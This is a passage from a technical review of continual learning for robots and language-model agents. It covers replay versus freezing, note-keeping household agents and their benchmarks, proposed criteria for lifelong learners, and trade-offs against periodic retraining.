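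CLARE, which freezes the original policy, kept the basic tasks well but learned almost none of the longer ones, even though it had averaged 83.6% on 40 LIBERO tasks. Zhenlin He and colleagues found a similar problem when they froze most of SPARE. In a smaller test, SPARE's success rate on new tasks in phase 2 was then 8.0%, compared with 37.8% when the shared parts could change. Freezing may work when new tasks are close to what the model already does, but these kitchen tasks evidently required changes to the shared weights.

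These low success rates may improve. RoboCasa365 has a separate test of 50 tasks that are not learned in sequence, on which Pi0.5 averaged 16.9%. In October, *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reported 77.0% with a system that keeps its robot model frozen and improves the software around it.

### Does experience with many tasks help with the next?

Nasiriany and colleagues also tested whether earlier training reduces how many demonstrations later tasks need. They trained GR00T on 300 tasks together and then on 50 target tasks, some of them new. With 50 demonstrations per target task, the model succeeded 35.9% of the time. Without training on the first 300 tasks, it needed 150 demonstrations per target task to reach 34.3%.

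Training on a wider variety of tasks also seemed to help. With 50 demonstrations of each target task, success on target tasks missing from the earlier training was 23.8% when that training covered 50 tasks and 32.3% when it covered 300. The larger set also contained more demonstrations, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

A lifelong learner should gain from experience in this way, but the model learned the 300 tasks together, and the researchers didn't check how many it could still do afterwards. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit from 300 tasks learned one after another.

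### Comparing the two studies

With replay, both the robot arms and the simulated kitchen robot largely keep their old skills. The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether continual learning works, mostly because only one originally used replay. They still differ in how well the robots learned new tasks. The arms mastered nearly every one, with 300 to 500 demonstrations per task, while the kitchen robot had 100 demonstrations of much longer tasks.

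Replay doesn't always work this well on physical robots. Zhenlin He and colleagues taught a different two-armed robot five tasks in three stages, with about 90 demonstrations per task. With replay and a saved copy, the robot's success rate on folding cloth and handing over a garment fell from 32% to 4% after it learned one more task. With SPARE, the rate fell from 46% to 22%. Both policies had learned these tasks poorly, and half-learned skills may be easier to lose. The researchers also replayed old data less often than Zhu and colleagues did and counted only complete successes.

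The kitchen test was also shorter than its 125 tasks suggest. The simulated robot learned them in four large groups, so it switched to new material only three times, while the real robot arms switched nine times in the mixed stream. Neither experiment tested learning a hundred tasks one by one, or whether the retained skills survive changed conditions. In simulation, Pi0 lost most of its abilities when conditions changed.

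## Household agents that learn by keeping notes

Unlike the robots in the experiments so far, which learned by changing their weights, many agents built in 2026 learn with their weights fixed. A language model chooses the actions, and the agent keeps what it learns as text, which the model reads before the next task. New learning can't overwrite old weights, so catastrophic forgetting in its original form can't occur. The agent may still fail to find what it stored, or fail to improve as its notes accumulate.

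An early example is the agent in *CLIN* (2023), which did simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. It improved over repeated trials of the same task, and its stored lessons raised its first-try performance on new tasks by 13 points.

### What changes when the weights don't

The software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and actions is called a harness. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe learning in such a system with one rule:

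$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for everything the harness has stored, $e$ for the new experience, and $U$ for the procedure that turns experience into learning. Ordinary training changes $\theta$. If the weights are fixed, only the stored state can change:

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

A household agent can learn from past attempts by keeping complete records of them in its model's context, the material the model processes before choosing each action. This is called in-context learning. Alternatively, the model can write a short summary of what it learned, and only the summary is put in the context. If an agent fails to switch on a lamp from across the room, the full record will include every action it tried and what happened. The summary might just be "walk to the lamp before using the switch".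 The full record keeps details that the summary may leave out, but it takes up more of the context.

The agent can use both kinds of memory as soon as they enter its context, without the training that examples in a replay buffer require. This makes them a little like new memories in the hippocampus.

### Practice in a simulated home

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared these two methods on simulated household tasks. The benchmark has 168 basic tasks and 100 advanced tasks with about twice as many goals each. In one basic task, the agent has to turn off the overhead light and open the media cabinet before a film. In one advanced task, it has to turn off the bedroom lamp, open the study desk, shut the bedside drawer and throw away an old remote control.

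Huang and colleagues mapped out in advance the situations that could arise in each task and the actions that lead from one to another, so the agent doesn't move freely around the home. At each step, it sees a picture and picks from a short list of actions (four in the published examples). Some of the actions are impossible at that moment, and others lead away from the goal. The shortest route takes 6 steps in a basic task and 12 in an advanced one. In the test, an agent fails if it needs more than three extra steps.

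The researchers combined four harnesses with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Before each advanced task, the agent practised two related basic tasks. These are the success rates on advanced tasks, in percent:

| Harness | Model | No practice | Past attempts in context | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 8 | 44 | 33 |
| Hermes | GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 16 | 34 |
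| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Terra | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 52 | 26 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 | 31 | 25 |

Practice helped in every row. The average rose from 8% to 35% with past attempts and to 30% with summaries. Neither method was consistently better. With GPT-5.6 Terra, past attempts did twice as well as summaries in the Codex harness but less than half as well in the Hermes harness.

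Two practice tasks is very little compared with the 50 or more demonstrations per task that the robot policies usually needed, but those policies had to learn how to move. An agent that picks "open the cabinet" from a list never has to find the handle or pull it, so this experiment measures flexibility in planning but not motor skill.

### What the agents may have learned

Every goal in this benchmark requires the agent to look at the object, walk to it and then operate it, in that order. In the film task, the right first choice is effectively to notice that the light is on. The benchmark counts walking to the light or switching it off as impossible at that point, although most people would probably have started by walking over.

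An agent that makes this mistake once per goal wastes two steps in a basic task and can still finish. In an advanced task with four goals, it wastes four steps, one too many to finish. This may partly explain why agents without practice completed about half of the basic tasks but so few of the advanced ones. Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash, for instance, succeeded without practice in 28% of tasks with three goals but only 8% of those with four.

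Practice also reduced the share of impossible actions that the Qwen3.8-Flash agents chose, by 13 to 20 percentage points. Much of what the agents learned may therefore have been how this simulator works, rather than household skills they could recombine, which the benchmark is meant to test. But this can't explain all of the benefit of practice, because a gap remained between practised and unpractised agents even with six extra steps, enough to make up for one impossible action per goal.

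To help settle this, the researchers could run a simple control: describe the look, walk and operate routine to an unpractised agent in one sentence, and measure how much of the gain from practice this reproduces. Practice on unrelated basic tasks would be another good comparison.

### Does more practice help?

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of practice tasks from zero to six, using Hermes and OpenClaw with Qwen3.8-Flash. The success rate was 8–10% with no practice and 28–40% after one task, but showed no clear trend with further tasks. They conclude that current agents can't extract enough new information from additional experience.

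The first jump is too large to be chance, but the test is less informative about what happens afterwards. If an agent succeeds at a proportion $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

for a score of 40% on 100 tasks. The uncertainty in the difference between two such scores is about seven points, or somewhat less if both agents find the same tasks hard. A real improvement of ten points between one practice task and six could therefore go unnoticed in a single curve. There were four curves, and none of them rose consistently, so a large further gain is unlikely. A slow one is still possible. Scores also seem to vary between runs, since OpenClaw with Qwen3.8-Flash got 5% without practice in the main experiment and at least 8% in this one.

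If the agents mostly learned the simulator's routine, the flat curves are less discouraging, because the second practice task contains the same routine as the first and would have left them little new to learn. In a proper test of scalability, each new practice task would have to teach something that later tasks require.

The agent also had only six practice tasks, which is a short span for lifelong learning. The researchers picked practice tasks related to each test, so the agent never had to search a large collection of notes for the right one. They also didn't retest the agent on old tasks after it had learned many others, so the benchmark doesn't measure retention over a long series of tasks.

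### Notes that get in the way

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) did test retention in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, and found that interference can come back when an agent retrieves its notes, because only a few notes fit in the context and old and new ones compete for space. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, another simulated household, on two kinds of task, "put X in Y" and "put a clean X in Y". The agents practised 200 tasks of each kind and stored either full records of their attempts or short general lessons.

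The next table gives success rates on the cleaning tasks, in percent. The last row follows from the published backward transfer (BWT), which was −5.5 for full records and −3.5 for lessons.

| Practice before the test | Full records | Short lessons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 |
| Cleaning tasks only | 80.5 | 65.5 |
| Plain tasks, then cleaning tasks | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Cleaning tasks, then plain tasks | 75.0 | 62.0 |

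Full records of the plain tasks hurt performance because they contain a complete procedure (take the object, go to the place, put it down) with no cleaning step. The harm was concentrated in tasks the model couldn't do without memory, where success was 26 points lower than for an agent that had practised only cleaning.

Hu, Long and Wang conclude that abstract lessons are safer to reuse than full records, because practising the plain tasks first raised the score by 6.5 points with lessons and lowered it by 9.5 with full records. But the two final scores were almost equal, and lessons gained more partly because they started much lower. In the last row, full records lost two points more to later practice, a difference well within chance with 100 test tasks, and still finished 13 points ahead.

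Storing each lesson separately doesn't reliably help. In BabyAI, a simpler simulated world, the researchers compared this method with bundling all the lessons from one attempt. Separate storage increased the benefit to the next task from 9 to 15 points when the earlier lessons were varied. When they were nearly identical, it turned a benefit of 7.5 points into a loss of 1 point, because the agent couldn't usefully tell the entries apart. This could be a problem for a household agent that does the same chores every day.

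How much memory helps also depends on the order of tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built controlled streams of coding, online research and language reasoning tasks, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. They compared these with ordinary streams, where earlier work may not be useful. The controlled streams showed more clearly which memory designs help an agent learn. In ordinary streams and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

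EmbodiedCLBench resembles the controlled kind because its practice tasks always relate to the test. Its gains are therefore probably larger than a household agent would get from its owner's everyday requests, which may not relate to the next task.

### An exam in office work

The *Continual Learning Exam*, also from October 2026, is much longer. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer responsible for a processor design compares two versions of it, investigates a faulty counter, adapts a repair, checks the security fixes and writes a notice for customers. A submission has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages about 27 items. If the agent fails a level, the task ends and all its remaining levels count as failed.

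Zhao and colleagues ran 17 combinations of harness and model through all the tasks in a fixed order. The weights stayed fixed, and the agents could carry notes from one task to the next. In one run, they had a single submission per level. In a separate run, an agent that failed a level received feedback on the general area of the fault and could revise its work once. These are some of the results, in percent:

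| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and revision | All five levels passed, feedback and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8 | 33.2 | 12.5 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

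The best system passed 47.7% of levels, and feedback with one revision added a median of 5.3 points across the 17 combinations. Neither figure measures learning from earlier tasks. The 47.7% combines what the model could do at the start with anything it learned during the tasks. The 5.3 points combine the value of feedback with that of a second attempt, which would probably raise scores even without feedback. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the harness to its initial state before every task.

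With one submission, the median system also passed a larger share of the fifth levels it reached (75%) than of the second levels (50%). This may not be a sign of learning, because agents reach a fifth level only in tasks where they have already passed four, and these are mostly the tasks that suit them best.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse in OpenClaw when it was allowed a second attempt. A second attempt can't turn a pass into a fail, so the drop may be chance, although misleading notes from earlier feedback could also have contributed. A difference of a few points between two runs of this exam is weak evidence.

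### Subtracting what the agent could already do

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that, in a test of learning, an agent's history must contain something that improves later behaviour, and the experimenter needs a matched agent without that history. EmbodiedCLBench meets this standard better than the exam does, because the same agents also attempted the advanced tasks without practice. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also makes such a comparison, between agents that keep their notes through 100 tasks and agents that lose their history and notes before every task.

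Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turned the comparison into a score. They run each system with its accumulated experience and again without it, and calculate

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of 1, has captured 0.15/0.60, or 25%, of the available improvement.

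Each of the six sets of tasks contains something an agent can discover only by doing the tasks, though none of them are household chores. In one set, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and does better the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context had the highest gain, 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it edited itself. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems, which is a bit too general. With GPT-5.4, a system called Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, gained 20.2%, against 20.1% for the full history. A full history will also eventually stop fitting in the context, and these sequences were only tens of problems long.

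The researchers also separated gains that appear immediately after conditions change, which depend on reusing old knowledge, from gains that develop later. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no immediate gains. It adapted to each new set of conditions but carried little over from the previous one. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most but adapted more slowly, so the tension between stability and plasticity remains even when all the weights are fixed.

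### Would stronger models learn more?

Much stronger models than the two in EmbodiedCLBench existed by December 2026. They would probably do better on the advanced tasks, but higher scores wouldn't necessarily mean they learn more from practice. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% from experience, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. When Zhao and colleagues compared three generations of Gemini Flash on their exam, the newest, 3.8, passed fewer levels than 3.7 both with and without feedback.

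Repeating EmbodiedCLBench with the latest models would be fairly easy, because its situations are mapped out in advance and nobody needs to run the simulator. A strong model might work out the look, walk and operate routine during its first test and need no practice. It would then gain less from experience even as its success rate rose, and harder tasks would be needed to test whether it keeps learning.

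## How the tests differ from an animal's life

A squirrel has to notice for itself when the food supply changes. It can't start the day over after a mistake, and it has to keep feeding itself while it learns. Most experiments on robots and household agents remove these difficulties. Meinert and colleagues call for agents that learn without task labels or resets, and while in use.

### Three conditions

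Learning is task-free if nobody tells the agent which task it faces or when the task has changed. People may still give it goals, such as "clear the table". A task label identifies which behaviour the agent should use, while a task boundary marks when the learning algorithm should store examples or, in EWC, calculate which weights matter. A system can need only one of these. For example, 3RL infers the current task from recent states, actions and rewards, so its policy needs no label. But in the published version, the training algorithm kept old and new tasks' experience in separate stores, so it needed task boundaries.

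Learning is non-episodic if the agent has one uninterrupted life. In LIBERO, the simulator resets the scene for every attempt, so the robot can practise the same situation many times and never has to clean up after a failure. Resets can also shape what an agent learns. Burda and colleagues rewarded game-playing agents only for encountering things they couldn't predict (described by Meinert and colleagues). Dying sent these agents back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, so the reset discouraged dying.

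Learning is online if it continues while the system is in use. Its weights don't have to change, as long as new experience can affect later behaviour. A household agent that keeps written notes could therefore learn online, but in experiments so far, researchers have divided its experience into clearly marked tasks.

Small experiments have met all three conditions. Anand and Precup put an agent in Jelly Bean World, a simulated grid world, where the rewards changed repeatedly without warning and the world never reset. The agent estimated the value of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as the sum of two parts:

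$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{permanent}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{transient}}(s,a)$$

The permanent part of the agent's value estimate changes slowly, while the transient part learns quickly and fades. Suppose an action has usually been worth 5 but is currently worth 8. The permanent part stays near 5 and the transient part rises to about 3. If the value later returns to 5, the agent only has to lose the temporary correction. This method worked in simple worlds with a few discrete actions, which are much simpler than everyday physical tasks such as folding laundry.

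### Limited resources and only one life

Storing all past experience or adding a model for every task takes more memory and computation as tasks accumulate, so Meinert and colleagues want explicit limits on storage, model size and computation. The limits have to be tight enough to matter, because a large enough model can hide the problem. Ten LIBERO tasks probably don't come close to filling a network with three billion parameters. Researchers often limit the number of stored examples but give much less attention to limiting computation.

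Researchers may tune settings such as the learning rate, or how often to replay old examples, by running the whole task sequence with several values and reporting the best result. This is called lifetime tuning, and it uses information that an agent with only one life couldn't have. Choosing the scale of a robot's actions based on tasks it hasn't met yet also leaks information about the future.

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes tuning a system by trying 90 combinations of settings. All 90 learned ten tasks, then the best 45 went on to 20 tasks, the best 23 to 50, and the best 10 to 100. This is a sensible way to save computation, since it needed 2,540 units of training instead of 9,000, where one unit is one combination learning one task. But a robot already working in someone's kitchen can't go back and repeat its first 50 tasks with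 a different learning rate.

A ban on all tuning would be too strict, because evolution tuned the settings animals are born with over many earlier lives. The fair equivalent is to tune a system on some lifetimes and test it on others, much as Pusch and colleagues did with random seeds in their stability-gap experiments.

### Ten properties

Task-free, non-episodic, online learning is the first of ten properties that Meinert and colleagues want in a single agent. The list overlaps with the six capabilities described earlier for a packing robot, but it also includes looking, remembering and planning. Existing mechanisms provide many of these properties separately, though often only in part.

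The second is lasting stability and plasticity. CLEAR, a replay method for reinforcement learning, has unusually direct evidence for both. An agent cycling through several tasks kept its earlier performance and learned a new test task about as fast late in training as early on. The experiment didn't test whether the agent could abandon behaviour that had become wrong.

The next three properties concern resources:

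- Bounded adaptive capacity means staying within fixed limits by sharing, compressing or discarding what the agent has learned. Veniat and colleagues built networks for new tasks partly out of modules from old ones, so related tasks needed fewer extra parameters.
- Adaptive hierarchical computation means spending little effort on easy problems and more on hard ones. Graves designed a network that chooses how many processing steps to take for each input.
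- Active sensing means choosing what to look at. A model by Mnih and colleagues examined one small part of an image at a time and learned to find a digit among clutter. Its computing cost didn't depend on the size of the image.

Another three concern knowledge, including persistent memory, which means keeping information until it becomes useful, and long-range credit, which means tracing a late result back to the action that caused it. A system called Temporal Value Transport searches its memory for earlier events connected with a later reward and gives them some of the credit.

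Reward-independent learning means picking up useful knowledge before any reward for it. In experiments that the psychologist Edward Tolman reviewed, rats explored a maze without finding food. Once food appeared, they improved abruptly and nearly caught up with rats that had been rewarded from the start. The artificial agent Plan2Explore also learns how its world works before it receives a task, but its designers decide when exploration ends.

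Predictive world modelling means learning what would follow from different actions, and correcting those predictions when the world changes. An early system called Dyna did this in small navigation problems, but larger systems have had less success. In the LoCA test, the reward changed in one part of the world, and the agent had to work out how this affected places it didn't revisit. Two neural systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly because their large replay buffers were full of outdated experience. When the researchers emptied the buffers, the systems forgot what they had learned about places they no longer visited. Replay did so well in the robot experiments partly because the old tasks never changed.

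The last two properties concern decisions. An agent has to weigh outcomes that differ in timing, purpose and risk. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a consequence $d$ steps away by $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The agent will then accept a later penalty $C$ in return for an immediate benefit $B$ whenever

$$B > \gamma^d C$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 1,000 steps later counts as only 0.04. A long-lived agent that discounts future penalties this heavily could do itself serious harm. Chow and colleagues developed methods that instead limit the probability that the total penalty exceeds a harmful level.

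Concurrent hierarchical planning means building long plans from reusable parts and carrying out several at once, as a cook does when chopping vegetables while the water boils. A system called LiSP learns skills, plans sequences of them and replans after every action, but it hasn't been shown to manage overlapping plans.

Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten properties in one agent. They are probably right that none exists, but a list this long makes such a gap likely. They call the list opinionated and accept that an agent might learn continually without having every property on it.

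Success on one property of lifelong learning doesn't guarantee success on another. In Forager, a grid world where the agent sees only its surroundings, methods that preserve plasticity kept the network able to learn but didn't recover information that was out of view. Testing only plasticity would not have revealed this problem. A simple fading record of recent rewards helped much more with the missing information.

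### A world of coloured beans

To test several properties together, Meinert and colleagues propose a game set in a two-dimensional grid that never resets. The agent sees the 625 cells around it, of which about six contain a bean under the default settings. It can walk, eat, and carry one bean. Its food and water levels start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step, and either one costs reward once it drops below zero:

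$$p_t = \min(s_t, 0) + \min(h_t, 0)$$

where $s_t$ is the food level and $h_t$ the water level.

There are four kinds of bean:

| Bean | Effect |
|---|---|
| Satiety | Food +3 |
| Hydration | Water +10 |
| Bitter | Reward −10 |
| Salty | Food +10 at once, water −10 ten steps later |

Suppose an agent with a water level of 5 eats a salty bean. Ten steps later the level is 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, and the agent loses 6 points of reward on every step until it finds water. If it was carrying a hydration bean, it can eat that and return to 4. The salty bean is therefore worth eating only with some preparation. The agent can see that it is carrying something but not which bean, so it has to remember which one it picked up.

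The agent also earns up to 1 point per step for standing in bands of light that drift slowly across the world. It has to leave the light to look for food and then return. Beans don't grow back, so it has to move on, and it gets no signal when it crosses into a new region, where the same kinds of bean may have different colours. When the agent returns to an earlier region, the old colours return too, so an experimenter can check whether it has retained what it learned about them.

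For roughly the first 1,000 steps, food and water have no direct effect on reward unless the agent eats salty beans. An agent that notices the beans' effect then should recover faster when it first runs short of food or water. This is a neat version of Tolman's maze, but a proper test would need to compare the agent with a matched one that lacked the early experience.

This is so far a proposal, and Meinert and colleagues haven't compared any agents on it or worked out how long a test should last. The default game provides little information about rare risks and doesn't measure the three resource properties. Its simple images and small set of actions leave out most of what makes physical robots hard to train, such as gripping a slippery cup. Meinert and colleagues also suspect that an agent built on a large language model could solve the game using prior knowledge, which would be weak evidence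 of continual learning.

Five of the paper's nine authors work for FractalBrain, a London company that also hosts a version of the game for human players. The company builds learning systems and could benefit if other researchers adopted its standard. The choice of ten properties therefore needs support from people outside the company, though this interest doesn't make the three conditions less reasonable.

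### Why not just retrain?

Machines have options that animals lack. Engineers can store a robot's experience, periodically retrain it from scratch and copy the result to a thousand other robots. If this works, it may not matter that the robot can't learn as a squirrel does. Retraining from new weights also avoids the gradual loss of plasticity.

Retraining needn't be very expensive either. Suppose 100 equally large tasks arrive one by one, and the cost of training is proportional to the amount of data. Retraining on everything after each task costs as much as 5,050 single tasks, but retraining after every tenth task costs only 550:

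$$1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5050, \qquad 10 + 20 + \dots + 100 = 550$$

Some industrial systems are already designed this way. The factory-control system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) checks its models every week and retrains them if performance has dropped too far, the equipment has changed or enough new data have arrived.

*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) measured the benefit of retraining eight forecasting setups whenever a statistical test detected a change in the data. The setups predicted heating demand in Munich from 2021 to 2024. Retraining improved average accuracy in every year. Over the whole period, it cut one setup's error from 30.0% to 19.3% but made two others less accurate. Retraining the full set took about three minutes. Two large pretrained models did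 better still without any training on the Munich data, so the best solution in this case involved neither retraining nor continual weight updates.

Another option is to leave the old models unchanged. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept a separate defect detector for each type of product and sent each image to the matching detector. Their system correctly routed all 10,900 images in a mixed set of 30 industrial and medical categories. Adding a product didn't require retraining the earlier detectors, but the number of detectors grows with the number of products.

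Copying skills between robots is less reliable. It should work well between identical robots in similar places, but Pi0 lost most of its old abilities when the camera or lighting changed. A skill copied to a robot in a different kitchen may fail for the same reason.

Retraining can also be too slow. *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (2026) deals with predicting late deliveries as conditions change. Nobody knows for certain whether a delivery will be late until it is due, so the correct answers needed for retraining arrive when the predictions are no longer useful. Its method adapts to new data before those answers are available.

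*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns requests into settings for a computing platform. Finding the correct answer for each training example requires a search, and retraining on all past data at every update would exceed the platform's budget. The system can instead keep a limited number of examples from each earlier stage. Retraining then takes less computation, but the number of stored examples still grows with every stage.

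*On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (2025) considers factories that make small batches of many different products. There are so many possible configurations that training one inspection model for all of them is impractical for a small device on the production line. Keeping a separate detector for each would also be impractical.

Sometimes the old data are missing or can't be shared. Chae and colleagues consider factories that no longer have the images of earlier products. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) studies a system that monitors ultrasonic welding and has to learn three new conditions involving damaged tools, under different limits on what information a site may release. Its dataset has only 270 observations, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of how common the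 problem is.

Old data can also become wrong. If a factory adopts stricter quality standards, some products once labelled acceptable are now defective, and retraining on the old labels would teach a model the old standard. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, lists changing quality standards among the practical difficulties that its tests leave out.

These cases show that retraining isn't always possible, but researchers cite several of them as reasons to study continual learning, and one company may be able to afford retraining that another can't. The comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (2026) is more informative because it measures what is lost when a model is updated without full retraining. In classifying X-ray diffraction measurements, a method that replayed a limited number of old examples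 and also imitated the previous model reached similar accuracy to full retraining with less training. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 after full retraining. That matters if someone uses the confidence score to decide which results to check by hand.

The two approaches can also work together. *When to Retrain* (2026) includes systems that make a small update after every observation and retrain fully from time to time. A household robot could adapt the same day its owner rearranges the kitchen, then retrain on its stored experience at the weekend. The small updates would still have to preserve its old skills, but only until the next weekend's retraining.
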